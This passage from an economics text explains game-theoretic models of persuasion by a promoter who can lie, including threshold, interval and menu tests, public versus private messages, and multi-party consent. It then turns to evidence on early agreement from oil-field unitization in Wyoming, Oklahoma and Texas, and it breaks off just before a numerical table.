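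If both sides rank the states the same way, v(θ) rises with θ, so the sum does too. The sum is negative below some cutoff and positive above it, so the best test is a threshold test. In the example where the board needs 0.6, η is 0.5 and the cutoff is 0.2. Dropping a state at the cutoff lowers the chief executive's payoff by 0.2 and raises the board's by 0.4.

The cutoff is never below zero. If it were, the other party would have to gain at the cutoff for the sum to be zero there. The other party would then also gain in every higher state, so it would accept even if the promoter dropped the projects she loses from.

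If the two sides rank the states in opposite ways, v(θ) falls as θ rises, and the best test depends on the shape of v. If v is concave (it falls ever faster), the sum is concave too and can be positive only over a single range, so the best test is an interval test, which passes the states in the middle. If v is convex (it falls ever more slowly), the sum can be positive at both ends and negative in between. The best test is then a tail test, which passes only the extreme states.

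These examples use two of Li and Xu's settings with invented numbers. In the first, a manager proposes a task of unknown difficulty to a worker. In the second, a political party wants a rival's support for a policy that could affect the next election. Each example has three equally likely states, and η is 1, so the sum is the two sides' total payoff.

| State | Promoter | Other party | Sum | Result |
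|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | −3 | 1 | −2 | Fail |
| Moderate task | 1 | 0 | 1 | Pass |
| Hard task | 2 | −3 | −1 | Fail |
| Policy helps the rival | −1 | 3 | 2 | Pass |
| Policy helps neither | −0.5 | −2 | −2.5 | Fail |
| Policy helps the promoter | 4 | −3 | 1 | Pass |

The manager could get the worker to accept hard tasks by mixing them with easy ones, but she would have to include three easy tasks for every hard one, and she loses 3 on each easy task. She does better by proposing only moderate tasks. After a fail, the task is equally likely to be easy or hard, so she expects −0.5 from it and forgoes it.

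The political party can't win support for the policy if the rival knows that it will help only the promoter. The party therefore uses a study that rules out only the moderate outcome, in which the policy hurts both sides, perhaps because a third party would benefit. The study doesn't show which side the policy will help, so the rival has an equal chance of gaining 3 or losing 3, and it agrees. Li and Xu describe this case as a theoretical possibility, and it seems hard to imagine a study that could rule out a moderate effect without hinting at who would win.

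If v falls in a straight line, the promoter's proposals are always bad news for the other party. Suppose θ is uniform between −0.5 and 1 and the other party's payoff is 0.1 − θ, so that party expects −0.15 without evidence. A truthful promoter would use a test that passes every state below 0.7. The average passing state is 0.1, so the other party would accept, and the project would go ahead 80 percent of the time. But the promoter likes the failing states best, so if she can lie, she will report that they passed. Li and Xu prove that with payoffs of this kind, no test can persuade a party that would refuse without evidence if the promoter can lie about the result.

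### Can the board be sure that she didn't look?

Learning less helps the promoter only if the other party knows how little she has learned. In the example with a cutoff of 0.2, suppose the chief executive can secretly obtain the full forecast after a fail. One time in six, she will find that θ is between 0 and 0.2. She will then report a pass, because the launch would gain her 0.1 on average. If the board suspects this, it no longer expects an average profit of 0.6 from a proposal, and it rejects every plan.

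The temptation is small, though, because looking at the forecast after a fail is worth only 0.1/6, or about 0.017, to the promoter. If the forecast costs more than that, she won't look, and the board can trust the original test. Li and Xu assume that research is free, but here a small cost for extra research makes her more credible.

The other important assumption is that the parties play the equilibrium that is best for the promoter, a choice Li and Xu describe as common practice. This sets aside the equilibrium, always possible with cheap talk, in which everyone ignores what the others say.

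The choice favors the promoter less than it seems to, because she has a veto. She can never gain by proposing a plan that failed the test. She would lose nothing by doing so if the board rejected every plan, but she would lose if the board accepted one by mistake. If she therefore proposes only plans that passed, the board can infer from a proposal that the plan passed, without having to trust what she says.

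The board exactly breaks even after a pass, so it might refuse. The promoter can avoid this by raising the cutoff from 0.2 to 0.21, which reduces her payoff only from 0.240 to 0.239. Such a change doesn't always work. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (2024) includes an example in which a promoter does best by providing no information if the listener breaks ties against her.

### When lying is possible but limited

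In Li and Xu's model, the promoter can tell any lie without penalty, and her only reason to be truthful is her own stake in the project. Other models limit the lies themselves, so even a promoter who gains from every launch can be believable.

The promoter's ability to lie may be limited if others can see how often she reports each result. For example, a university can't give every student an A without anyone noticing. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) assume that the promoter can misreport individual cases as long as the share of each message stays the same. They compare a used-car seller with a school that grades its students. The buyer and the employer face the same odds and payoffs as the party in the previous section's first example, so the best truthful test again passes 60 percent of the cars or students, and half of those that pass are good.

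The seller gains 1 from selling a good car and 2 from selling a bad one, because a good car is worth something to her unsold. Out of 100 cars, she can fail the 30 good ones and pass 30 more bad ones in their place. She still passes 60 cars, so nobody notices, and she gains an extra 30. Buyers expect this and buy nothing. The school gains 2 from placing a good student and 1 from placing a bad one, so swapping them would only hurt it, and employers can trust its grades. If a promoter gains the same amount from every launch, as in the previous section, she gains nothing by swapping and can achieve the full 60 percent.

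This works for institutions that report on many cases. A firm proposing a single joint venture has no grade distribution to show, although it could hire a consultant who has one.

Alternatively, the promoter may be able to interfere only some of the time. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022) suppose that the promoter announces how an institution will report. The institution follows this plan with probability χ, and otherwise she secretly chooses the message. In their example, a country's leader uses a central bank's report to persuade a firm to invest 0, 1 or 2. The economy is good or bad with equal probability, and the firm would invest 1 without a report. It invests 2 only if it thinks the economy is at least 75 percent likely to be good.

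| Chance that the bank is independent | Best report for the leader | Average investment | Firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right 75 percent of the time | 3/2 | 1/4 |
| 2/3 | Always right | 4/3 | 1/3 |
| Just below 2/3 | No information | 1 | 1/4 |

A weaker bank can be better for the firm, because the leader has to commission a more accurate report to make up for the chance that she interferes with it. But if the bank becomes slightly weaker still, the firm won't invest 2 even if she commissions a perfectly accurate report, and average investment drops suddenly from 4/3 to 1.

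The same thing happens with a yes-or-no project that is good 30 percent of the time. The promoter interferes with probability 1 − χ, and when she does, she reports a pass. The party accepts only if at most 3/7 of bad projects pass, so no projects go ahead if χ is below 4/7. If χ is at least 4/7, she can tighten the official test to offset her interference and still get 60 percent of projects launched. In a closely related model, Min (*Bayesian persuasion under partial commitment*, 2021) finds that a higher chance of being bound by her plan never hurts the promoter.

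In Guo and Shmaya's model, the promoter states how likely a project is to be good and pays a penalty, such as damage to her reputation, if such claims are wrong on average. Let λ be the penalty for each unit of error, where the error is the gap between the claimed and true probabilities multiplied by how often she makes the claim. In the example with 30 percent good projects, she claims "50 percent likely to be good" for 60 percent of all projects, and the claim is accurate. If she makes it slightly more often, each additional claim adds 1/2 to the error and λ/2 to her penalty. To keep her honest, the party must therefore consent with probability at most λ/2 when it hears the claim. The launch probability is then 0.3λ, up to the full 0.60 when λ reaches 2. Credibility falls gradually as λ falls, without the sudden drop that occurs when a promoter interferes with a fixed probability.

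When there are more than two states and the penalty is low, Guo and Shmaya's promoter makes more extreme claims than a truthful one would, because exaggerating an extreme claim produces a larger error. They suggest that this is why Airbnb requires its "superhosts" to cancel less than 1 percent of bookings. A guest who hears of a second cancellation after their own can be fairly sure the label is unreliable.

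They also checked the "hot home" label that the property website Redfin gives to listings it predicts have at least a 70 percent chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. Of 2,150 hot homes in Cook County, Illinois, only 53.1 percent had an accepted offer in that time. So the possibility of an outside check did not keep this forecast accurate, though the sample covers only one county over a few weeks.

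A promoter who can hide results but not forge them is in a much stronger position. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli 2025) studies a promoter who can run tests that the party can't observe and show only the results she likes. In some equilibrium, she does as well as a fully truthful promoter if she can always run at least one test and the party has a response that is bad enough for her, such as refusing in a yes-or-no project.

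*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) considers a public first test followed by secret ones. The promoter may lose some of her advantage if further evidence could help her after the first result and the party is unsure how many more tests she can run. This problem doesn't arise with the 60 percent test, because she already has consent after a pass, and after a fail everyone knows that the project is bad, so no genuine evidence could help her. Forgery is therefore a bigger threat to agreement than secrecy, and a partner who can insist on only one safeguard should ask to see original documents.

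When the listener has more than two choices, the best test may be more complicated than a single pass-or-fail cutoff, partly because the promoter may want to send several messages that lead to different actions. Kreutzkamp and Lou (2025), in *Persuasion without ex-post commitment*, study a promoter who commits to a test but not to reporting its result truthfully. Like Li and Xu, they find that better information lets her say more but makes her less credible, and they work out exactly when she gains from an imperfect test.

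Laboratory evidence supports the idea that commitment changes what people communicate. In theory, its effect depends on whether the listener can verify the messages. If messages are unverifiable, a promoter without commitment conveys nothing, so commitment makes her more informative. If she can hide the truth but not misstate it, listeners assume the worst about anything she withholds. Without commitment she therefore has to reveal everything, and commitment lets her reveal less. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested these opposite predictions and found that subjects responded to commitment broadly as predicted, although some deviated from the theory. The subjects weren't seeking agreement to a joint project, so the experiment doesn't show whether a promoter's own veto makes her proposals more believable.

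## What changes when the promoter faces unknown preferences or several parties?

The promoters in the previous section mostly knew what the other party wanted and had only one party to persuade. But a chief executive may not know what profit would satisfy her board, and a joint venture may need the consent of ten parties. As before, the promoter chooses her test openly, sees the result privately and can lie about it.

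### A choice of tests

A manager wants a worker to take on a task of unknown difficulty θ, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. The task is worth θ to her and λ − θ to him, so she prefers hard tasks and he prefers easy ones. The worker's type, λ, is the highest average difficulty he will accept. Li and Xu give an example in which λ is usually 2/3 but occasionally 1/3, and only the worker knows which. Suppose one worker in ten has the lower type.

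If the manager has to use the same test for everyone, she does best by passing every task above 0. These tasks have an average difficulty of 1/2, so only the higher type accepts, and her expected payoff is 0.9 × 1/4 = 0.225. She could get both types to accept by passing every task above −1/3, which lowers the average to 1/3, but her expected payoff would then be only 0.222.

She does better by letting the worker choose between two tests before she runs either.

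| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that pass | 0 to 1 | 1/12 to 7/12 |
| Chance of a pass | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Average difficulty after a pass | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Worth to a worker with λ = 2/3 | 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12 | 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12 |
| Worth to a worker with λ = 1/3 | 0 (he refuses) | 0 (he breaks even) |
| Average difficulty after a fail | −1/2 | −1/9 |

The higher type is willing to choose A, and the lower type is willing to choose B. The manager can break both ties by making B's band slightly narrower and easier. She has no reason to lie after a fail, because the average failing task is bad for her under either test. Her expected payoff rises to 0.225 + 0.1 × 1/12 = 0.233.

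A slightly different pair of tests gives the manager a higher payoff than this one, which Li and Xu call optimal when the lower type is rare enough. If she lowers A's cutoff from 0 to about −0.08, the additional tasks that pass do her almost no harm. The lower cutoff makes A more attractive to the higher type, so B can pass 34 percent of tasks instead of 25 percent without drawing that type away from A. Her payoff rises from 0.2333 to 0.2347.

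A truthful manager could replace the two tests with one that has three results: "moderate" for tasks between 1/12 and 7/12, "mixed" for the other tasks above 0, and "fail" for the rest. Both types would accept moderate tasks because they average 1/3, but only the higher type would accept mixed tasks, which average 2/3. Each type would then take on the same tasks as with two tests. But a manager who can lie will call every mixed task moderate, and the lower type will refuse everything. If he chooses test B in advance, a mixed task fails along with all the tasks below 0, and she no longer wants to propose it.

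Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2016), in *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, prove that a truthful promoter can achieve everything with a single test that it could with a menu of tests, provided the listener has two choices and payoffs are linear in the state. This equivalence breaks down if the listener has more than two choices or payoffs aren't linear.

### Why three tests are enough

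Li and Xu prove that a promoter who can lie never needs more than three tests in her menu when the payoffs are θ and λ − θ, however many types there are. One test passes every state above a cutoff, and any others each pass a band of states. Li and Xu contrast this with a 2023 model by Candogan and Strack, in which a truthful promoter's menu grows in proportion to the number of types.

The proof treats the menu as a price list. A worker who chooses a test with a chance p of passing and an average difficulty μ gets p(λ − μ), as if he bought the task with probability p at a price of μ. The manager gets pμ, which corresponds to a seller's revenue.

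In the standard version of this problem, a seller needs only one price. The manager faces two further limits, and each can add one test to the menu. First, if many tasks pass a test, the average θ among them can't be high. With θ uniform between −1 and 1, the probability of passing, p, can be at most 1 − μ, where μ is that average. Second, the manager must not want to propose a task that fails. This matters only if the average task is good for her, which it isn't in the example above, so two tests are enough there.

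Li and Xu also construct a case that needs all three. Difficulty is uniform between −1/3 and 2/3, so the average task is worth 1/6 to the manager. Nearly all workers have a λ of 2/3, and a few have 1/2 or 7/24. She would like to offer the workers with a λ of 7/24 a test that passes 8/15 of tasks, with an average difficulty of 7/24. But the failing tasks would then average 1/42, which is above zero, so she would propose them too.

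She therefore has to let that test pass 4/7 of tasks, at which point the failing ones average zero. This makes the test more attractive to the middle group, so she has to improve that group's own test too. The three tests end up passing 57, 62 and 67 percent of tasks, with average difficulties of 0.29, 0.31 and 0.33, which are so similar that few managers would bother to offer all three.

Like a single test, a menu can't help here if every type would refuse without evidence.

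Li and Xu work out the menu only for opposed interests, but a menu can also help when both sides prefer higher states. Suppose a plan's profit is uniform between −1 and 1, and a board needs an average profit of either 0.4 or 0.8. The chief executive could offer one test that passes every plan above 0 and another that passes plans between 0.675 and 0.925. A board that needs 0.4 values both tests at 0.05, so it is willing to choose the first, while a board that needs 0.8 breaks even on the second. This menu beats any single test if the probability that the board needs only 0.4 is above 40 percent.

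### The most reluctant party

Now suppose the chief executive needs the consent of n parties, and the plan gives each party θ − δ, where δ is the average profit that party requires. Each party's δ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others, and only that party knows it.

Li and Xu show that only the most reluctant party, the one with the highest δ, matters here. All the parties hear the same report and prefer higher profits, so if that party accepts, the rest do too. Their consent also provides no information about the plan, because each party knows its own δ but has no private evidence about θ. The chief executive can therefore treat the group as a single party whose δ is the highest of the n.

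When both sides prefer higher states, the best single test is a cutoff, c. Plans that pass have an average profit of (1 + c)/2, and all n parties accept them with probability ((1 + c)/2)ⁿ. Her expected payoff is

(1 − c²)/4 × ((1 + c)/2)ⁿ.

It is highest at c = n/(n + 2), and the launch probability is then

1/(n + 2) × ((n + 1)/(n + 2))ⁿ.

The table compares this test with two alternatives. In the first, the chief executive learns θ exactly and nobody else can check it, so the parties learn only that θ is above 0. In the second, everyone sees θ.

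| Parties | Best cutoff | Launch, only she sees θ | Launch, best test | Launch, everyone sees θ | Her payoff, only she sees θ | Her payoff, best test | Her payoff, everyone sees θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.148 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.125 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.063 | 0.105 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 5/6 | 0.0005 | 0.035 | 0.045 | 0.0002 | 0.032 | 0.042 |

With ten parties, the most reluctant one requires a profit of 0.91 on average. The best test passes only one plan in twelve, and when a plan passes, all ten parties accept it just 42 percent of the time. If the chief executive learned θ exactly, the parties could infer from her proposals only that the average profit is 0.5, and all ten would accept about one time in a thousand. Committing to learn less raises her payoff by a fifth with one party and more than a hundredfold with ten.

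The promoter would do better still if everyone could see θ. In the earlier examples of persuasion, she gained by mixing bad projects with good ones, but there she knew exactly how much evidence each party needed. Without that knowledge, she can lose approval for her best plans by using a pass-or-fail test. A party that requires 0.95 refuses every plan that passes, even one worth 0.99, because it can't tell that plan from weaker ones.

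The other parties would also gain from openness, since each one's expected payoff is half of hers in the last two cases. She can't get the same result just by announcing θ, because she would always announce 1. If she has documents that prove the value of θ, she should show them.

The promoter would also gain from knowing the parties' requirements. If she knew the highest δ, she could set the cutoff just high enough to satisfy that party, and the launch probability with ten parties would rise from 0.035 to 0.091. But asking the parties would not work, because they would gain by overstating their requirements. A single party that requires 0.6 and says so gets a cutoff of 0.2 and breaks even. If it says 0.8, it gets a cutoff of 0.6, and only the plans it likes pass.

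As with private values earlier, most of the loss comes from the δs being independent. If all ten had the same δ, the chief executive could use the one-party test and launch 22 percent of plans.

### Speaking in public or in private

A promoter with several parties to persuade can address them all in an open meeting or talk to each one alone. *Going Public* shows that a promoter who can lie gains nothing from talking to them separately, even though doing so lets her tell each party what it wants to hear.

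In this model, the project launches only if at least k of n parties accept the promoter's proposal. Making the proposal costs her a little, so she makes it only if she expects to gain from a launch. Each party also has a small chance of voting at random by mistake, so one more supporter always makes a launch at least slightly more likely.

When the promoter communicates with each party privately, the argument for a single party applies to each of them separately. She wants the party's vote whenever she proposes a plan, and nobody else hears what she tells it, so she always sends the most persuasive message. Each party therefore learns nothing from her message beyond the fact that she proposed the plan, and she could get the same outcome by announcing the proposal publicly.

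A public message can be more believable, because the words that win one party's support may lose another's. *Going Public* gives a numerical example with two parties, where either one's approval is enough. The state θ is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the project gives the promoter θ, the first party θ − 0.6 and the second party 0.4 − θ. The first party accepts if it expects θ to be at least 0.6, and the second accepts if it expects θ to be at most 0.4. If the promoter proposes every project with a positive θ and says nothing more, both parties expect θ to be 0.5 and refuse.

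Instead, she can use a test with two passing results and announce the result in public.

| Result | States | Chance | Average θ | Who accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 0.15 to 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.4 | Second party |
| Outer | 0 to 0.15 and 0.65 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.6 | First party |
| Fail | Below 0 | 0.50 | −0.5 | Not proposed |

Each passing result wins exactly one vote, so she gains nothing by reporting one as the other. If we ignore the rare mistakes, every project with a positive θ goes ahead, and she expects 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.25.

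If the promoter spoke to each party privately, she would always tell the first "outer" and the second "middle", in case one of them voted no by mistake. Both would expect this and ignore her. The best she could do is raise the cutoff from 0 to 0.2, so that the average proposed project is worth 0.6 and the first party accepts. Her expected payoff would then be 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

The public test works, but it leaves each party with an expected payoff of −0.05. Each breaks even on the projects it approves and loses 0.2 on average on those the other approves.

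*Going Public* calls two parties conflicting allies when each shares some interests with the promoter but no single estimate of θ would satisfy both. For example, a politician who favors producers might chair a committee considering a trade bill. Some members will support the bill if it helps producers enough, and others if it doesn't hurt consumers too much. The chair becomes believable to one side by openly taking that side.

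When every party's payoff is linear in the state, public messages can be strictly better for the promoter only if two of the parties are conflicting allies. If there is such a pair, public messages are strictly better for at least some distributions of θ and some costs of proposing. The best public test never needs more than two passing results.

The promoter can gain very little by lying in private. If each party in the example has a 2 percent chance of voting at random, telling each one what it wants to hear raises the chance of a launch from 99.0 to 99.99 percent. A promoter who dislikes lying, or who worries that the parties will compare what they were told, might well give up roughly one percentage point to be honest.

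Private messages can be useful to a promoter who gains nothing from extra support. *Persuading part of an audience* (Salcedo, 2019) studies cheap talk in this setting. The promoter secretly picks a random part of her audience to persuade, and she is considerably more persuasive because she doesn't have to convince everyone.

### Why a truthful promoter prefers private messages

By contrast, a promoter who has to tell the truth can do better with private messages than with a public test. In the earlier example, there are three voters, the project is good 30 percent of the time, and two votes are enough to approve it. Each voter gains 1 from a good project, and the first, second and third voters lose 1, 2 and 3 from a bad one. A public test has to satisfy the second voter, so at most 45 percent of projects pass. The first voter would have accepted weaker evidence. Chan, Li and Wang (2015),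 in *Discriminatory Persuasion*, call such voters over-convinced and show that the promoter can use private messages to shift some of the excess evidence to voters who are harder to persuade.

Suppose 240 of 800 projects are good and 560 are bad. The promoter can commit to the following plan and tell each voter only whether to vote yes.

| Voters told to vote yes | Good projects | Bad projects |
|---|---|---|
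| First and second | 150 | 120 |
| Second and third | 90 | 0 |
| First and third | 0 | 30 |
| Nobody | 0 | 410 |

Of the projects on which the promoter advises the first voter to vote yes, 150 are good and 150 are bad, so he breaks even. The second voter faces 240 good projects and 120 bad ones, the third faces 90 and 30, and they also break even. All three follow the advice, and 390 of the 800 projects, or 49 percent, go ahead. If the promoter could lie, she would tell all three to vote yes on every project, and they would ignore her advice.

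Chan and colleagues also find this advantage in their later model with costly votes, but it depends on the promoter coordinating what each voter hears. Wang (2015), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Multiple Receivers*, assumes instead that each voter sees a separate run of the same test. A truthful promoter then does at least as well by showing results publicly as privately under every voting rule, including unanimity. A drug company, for example, would rather show all its trials to every group on a review board than show each group a separate trial.

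### What changes when everyone has a veto

*Going Public* also finds that, as voting mistakes become very rare, public messages can keep their advantage only if there is a gap in the set of θ values between 0 and 1 at which at least k parties would accept. In the two-party example, at least one party accepts when θ is below 0.4 or above 0.6, so the gap lies between 0.4 and 0.6.

If payoffs are linear, each party accepts either every value above some cutoff or every value below one. Under unanimity, the set of values that everyone accepts is the overlap of these ranges, so it can be empty but can't have a gap. When every party has a veto, then, both the mistakes and the advantage of public messages disappear.

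A more direct explanation is that the promoter can merge any two public results that each win everyone's consent into a single pass, as she could with one party. The proposal itself then conveys the pass.

If both parties in the example had to consent, no estimate of θ would satisfy both, so a project could pass only by mistake. If each party had a 2 percent chance of voting at random, the promoter would expect about 0.0025 from public messages and 0.0024 from private ones. As Bardhi and Guo's results implied earlier, a truthful promoter doesn't need to choose between public and private messages under unanimity either.

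These results assume that the promoter knows what each party wants. The following calculation, which isn't in *Going Public*, shows that unknown preferences can restore the advantage of speaking in public. Suppose both parties must consent and neither makes mistakes. Each is equally likely to be strict or flexible, and only the party itself knows which it is. A strict party has the same payoff as before, while a flexible one accepts any project that the promoter would want to propose.

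If the promoter publicly announces "middle" or "outer", one party certainly accepts and the other accepts if it is flexible. Every project with a positive θ therefore has an even chance of going ahead whichever result she announces, so she has no reason to lie. Her expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125.

If she spoke to each party privately, she would again tell each one whatever was most likely to persuade it, so both would ignore her. Her best option would then be to propose only projects above 0.2, which the first party always accepts and the second accepts half the time, for an expected payoff of 0.12. So if the parties want opposite things and she doesn't know how strict they are, she should make her case to all of them together, even though each has a veto.

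## Is agreement easier before the parties learn who will gain?

Parties that sign an agreement before they know their own payoffs have no private information to hide, and each judges the project by its average benefit. The workers, boards and partners in the previous section already knew what they wanted and could gain by hiding it.

In the earlier example, ten parties have independent payoffs, each equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 3. Before any of them learns its payoff, each expects +1, so all ten sign. If they wait until each privately knows its payoff, they launch the project only 6 percent of the time without payments and 21 percent of the time with the best possible payments.

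Parties who sign before learning their payoffs commit to some projects whose total payoff turns out to be negative. This hardly matters for ten parties, because it happens in only about two cases in a thousand. For two parties it happens in one case in eight. Even so, each of the two expects a payoff of 1.00 from signing early. That is more than the 0.95 expected from the best scheme with payments after they learn their payoffs, but less than the 1.04 expected from costless bargaining.

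Parties that decide early also miss some good projects. If payoffs ranged from −3 to 1, each party would expect −1 and nobody would sign. But if two parties waited to learn their payoffs, both would stand to gain one time in sixteen.

The parties can agree early even if their prospects are unequal. If everyone can see that one party is more likely to lose, the others can offer it a fixed payment, and it can't exaggerate its expected loss because it knows no more than they do. But the agreement must be binding, because signing early achieves little if a party can withdraw once it learns that it will lose.

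### Sharing an oil field

The best evidence on early agreement comes from American oil fields. Several firms often lease land above the same reservoir, and under the "rule of capture" the oil belongs to whoever pumps it out. Since oil flows underground, each firm tries to drain the reservoir before its neighbors do. Libecap and Wiggins (1985) describe the damage in *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation*. Rapid pumping lowers the pressure that pushes oil to the surface, so some of the oil becomes expensive to extract and some stays in the ground for good. Firms also drill far more wells than they need, and one acre in Kilgore, Texas, had 27 producing wells.

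The firms can avoid this by unitization, where they appoint one firm to run the whole reservoir and share the net revenue. A 1940s trade journal estimated that unitizing one common type of field early would yield two to five times as much oil as unrestrained drilling.

The hard part is agreeing on the shares. The firms set them once and never revise them, because once the operator closes some wells and uses others to inject water or gas, nobody can tell whose land the oil came from. Before drilling starts, all the leases look much alike, so the firms can simply set shares by acreage. After drilling, each firm knows most about the rock under its own lease. Its estimate of the lease's value depends on its engineers' judgment and on company records that the others can't check. A firm that thinks the proposed formula undervalues its lease may refuse to join.

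Firms negotiating over the Prentice field in west Texas produced estimates of porosity (the share of the rock that is empty space and can hold oil) that differed by 60 to 100 percent. Such disagreements helped delay a unit, an arrangement to operate the field jointly, for nine years. On the 71,000-acre Slaughter field, also in west Texas, the firms never agreed on a single unit and ended up with 28 separate operating areas. To stop oil from crossing the boundaries between them, they drilled 427 extra injection wells, which cost about $156 million.

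Libecap and Wiggins find that voluntary units usually form late in a field's life, when years of production have shown what each lease is worth. So firms agree fairly easily when either nobody or everybody knows the values, and have the most trouble in between. But by the time everybody knows, most of the damage to the reservoir is done.

### Three sets of rules

Libecap and Wiggins compare three sets of rules between 1948 and 1975.

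- Most oil land in Wyoming belonged to the federal government, which encouraged firms to form units before drilling, usually within six months of identifying a promising formation. A majority could form a unit.
- In Oklahoma, owners could form a compulsory unit with 85 percent support from 1945 and with 63 percent from 1951, but only after they had developed the field.
- In Texas, a unit covering a whole field needed everyone's consent, and the owners again had to develop the field first.

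The federal rules also protected firms whose land might turn out to be rich in oil. A lease earned a share of the revenue only after drilling showed that its area held commercial amounts of oil. A firm that thought the operator was neglecting its land could drill there itself and, if it found oil, recover a multiple of its costs.

The table shows the percentage of each state's oil that came from fieldwide units.

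| Year | Wyoming | Oklahoma | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 58 | 9 | 0 |
| 1960 | 64 | 24 | 7 |
| 1975 | 82 | 38 | 20 |

Large fields have more owners to satisfy, and nearly empty ones leave less to argue about. Libecap and Wiggins therefore used a regression to control for the average output of a state's fields and how much of the state's oil had already been extracted. They estimate that in 1975 federal policy raised Wyoming's share by 59 percentage points relative to Texas, and that Oklahoma's rules raised its share by 14.

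They also estimate the effect under average conditions over the whole period, at 58 points for Wyoming and 37 for Oklahoma. The Oklahoma figure looks like a mistake. Their published coefficients imply an effect of at most about 35 points, even for a state with no oil left, and the actual gap between Oklahoma and Texas averaged only 16 points. The 1975 estimate is more believable.

### What else was different

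With only three states, a regression can't separate the effect of a state's rules from the effect of anything else peculiar to that state. Wyoming differed from Texas in both the timing of agreements and the number of owners who had to consent. Oklahoma is a better comparison with Wyoming for timing, since a majority could force the rest to join in both states. In 1975 the gap between the two was 44 points.

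Some of that gap probably comes from federal ownership. The government earned royalties on the oil, so it had a reason to promote units, and it could reward firms for joining them. A firm could normally lease no more than 246,080 acres of federal land in a state, but land in a unit didn't count toward the limit, and the lease lasted as long as the unit did. Federal leases were also large, up to 2,560 acres for exploration, while the Oklahoma City field had about 85 leases of less than 50 acres each. Agreement is easier with fewer owners at any stage, as the earlier result on large groups implies.

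Small firms in Oklahoma and Texas also had privileges they would lose in a unit. Regulators let them drill more wells per acre than large firms, and set production quotas partly or wholly by the number of wells, so a small firm could drain its neighbors' oil. It knew before drilling that sharing by acreage would hurt it. Not knowing about the rock doesn't lead parties to agree early if they already know that they differ in some other way.

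The figure of zero for Texas in 1948 is almost no evidence about unanimity, because state antitrust law effectively made unitization illegal until 1949. Many Texas fields also had less need for units. In *Land Tenure Patterns and Unitization Legislation*, MacDonald drew random samples of fields from 1999 lists and found that a single operator controlled every lease in 65 percent of the Texas fields but only 18 percent of the Oklahoma fields. Units covered 4 percent of the Texas fields and 25 percent of the Oklahoma fields. If none of the single-operator fields had a unit, the rates among the other fields were about 11 and 31 percent.

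Among the largest fields, which rarely had a single operator, 46 percent in Texas and 91 percent in Oklahoma had units. Oklahoma's large fields also had about twice as many operators on average, which should have made agreement harder. This suggests that the consent rule mattered, although these fields don't help isolate the effect of timing.

Older federal fields are the best evidence on timing. Firms had developed these fields before trying to unitize them, and Libecap and Wiggins report that their talks dragged on and often broke down, just as they did in Texas and Oklahoma, even though the land had the same owner and firms had the same rewards for joining as on newer federal fields. Drillers discovered Salt Creek, Wyoming's largest field, in 1917, but it had no unit until 1939. Part of that delay has another cause, since Congress didn't add unitization to the federal leasing law until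 1930. Libecap and Wiggins don't count how many old fields stalled, so the evidence supports the view that early agreement is easier but doesn't show how much of the 44 points timing explains.

Wiggins, Hackett and Battalio (1991) studied bargaining in a laboratory experiment modeled on unitization negotiations, reported in *Imperfect Information, Multilateral Bargaining, and Unitization*. They conclude that imperfect information affects the sharing rules people adopt and undermines agreement, and they relate this to earlier bargaining experiments by Roth and his coauthors. Because laboratory subjects have no federal landlord or antitrust law to deal with, the result supports the view that imperfect information is itself an obstacle to agreement.

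Better timing can't make unanimous agreement possible in every field. Smith and Libecap (2001), in *Regulatory Remedies to the Common Pool*, show that when a field contains both oil and gas, there may be no unit plan that makes every owner better off than having no unit. In that case, forcing the owners into a unit unavoidably harms at least one of them.

### Holdouts and the law in Texas

Oklahoma's records give some idea of how often a veto might matter. Libecap and Wiggins sampled 261 fields whose files recorded the level of support, and in 134 of them some owners had not agreed. If Oklahoma had required unanimity, any of those owners could have blocked a fieldwide unit. Some might have signed if their signatures had been necessary, but some owners who did sign might have held out for a larger share.

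Texas still doesn't allow compulsory units of this kind. As of May 2025, under *Persons Bound by Agreements*, a section of the Texas Natural Resources Code, nobody has to join a unit and an agreement binds only those who sign it. Legally, an owner can keep its own land out but can't stop the others from forming a partial unit around it. *Cooperative Development*, the chapter that contains this section, also limits units to the part of a field that drilling has already "reasonably" defined, so owners can't use it to form the kind of unit that worked best on federal land.

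The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2001) of one reform bill noted that the last owner to sign has an incentive to hold out. A later bill, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 177* (2017), would have let a majority form units in depleting reservoirs, but it died in committee.

### Waiting for news

Parties that could agree immediately may still prefer to wait for more information. Whether waiting helps them depends on whether the information is about the project's total value or about who gets that value.

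In Ginzburg's railway example, the line costs each of the two regions 0.3 and the factory is worth 1 to the region that gets it, so their total payoff is 0.4 whichever region that is. The railway is therefore worth building in either case, and an announcement about the factory's location can only give one region a reason to veto it.

Now suppose that the regions would share the benefits equally, but the firm hasn't decided whether to build the factory. The chance that it will is 80 percent, and each region would then get 0.5. If the regions approve the railway at once, each expects 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.10. If they wait and build only if the firm goes ahead, each expects 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, provided the wait is short. Waiting keeps them from building the railway without the factory, and it doesn't endanger unanimous consent here because both regions will want the same thing after the firm announces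 its decision.

A test well can show that a whole oil field is dry or that most of the oil lies under one firm's land. Firms in federal units agree on a sharing rule before drilling the first well and decide how to develop the field afterward. They can then use what they learn about the total amount of oil without renegotiating how to share it.

In Ginzburg's general model, the cost of a project affects the delay. Two factions, A and B, replace the regions. News in B's favor can now come early too, though it tends to arrive later than news in A's favor. B still prefers to wait until A is about to withdraw, but may agree sooner out of impatience.

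In one of his numerical cases, A starts with a 60 percent chance of getting the benefit. The formulas give these results.

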